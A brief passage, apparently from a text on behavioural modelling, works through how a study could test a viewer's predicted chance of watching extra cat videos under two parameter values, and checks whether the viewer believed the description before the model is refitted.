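A description of four extra cat videos would work better, if the platform made it true for the study. B would watch 27% of the time with v = −1, and less than 1% with v = −2. A couple of dozen choices might be enough to show which value is closer. If B watched half of the cat videos, both versions of the model would have failed. Before changing b to fit the new result, the researcher should ask whether B believed the description.
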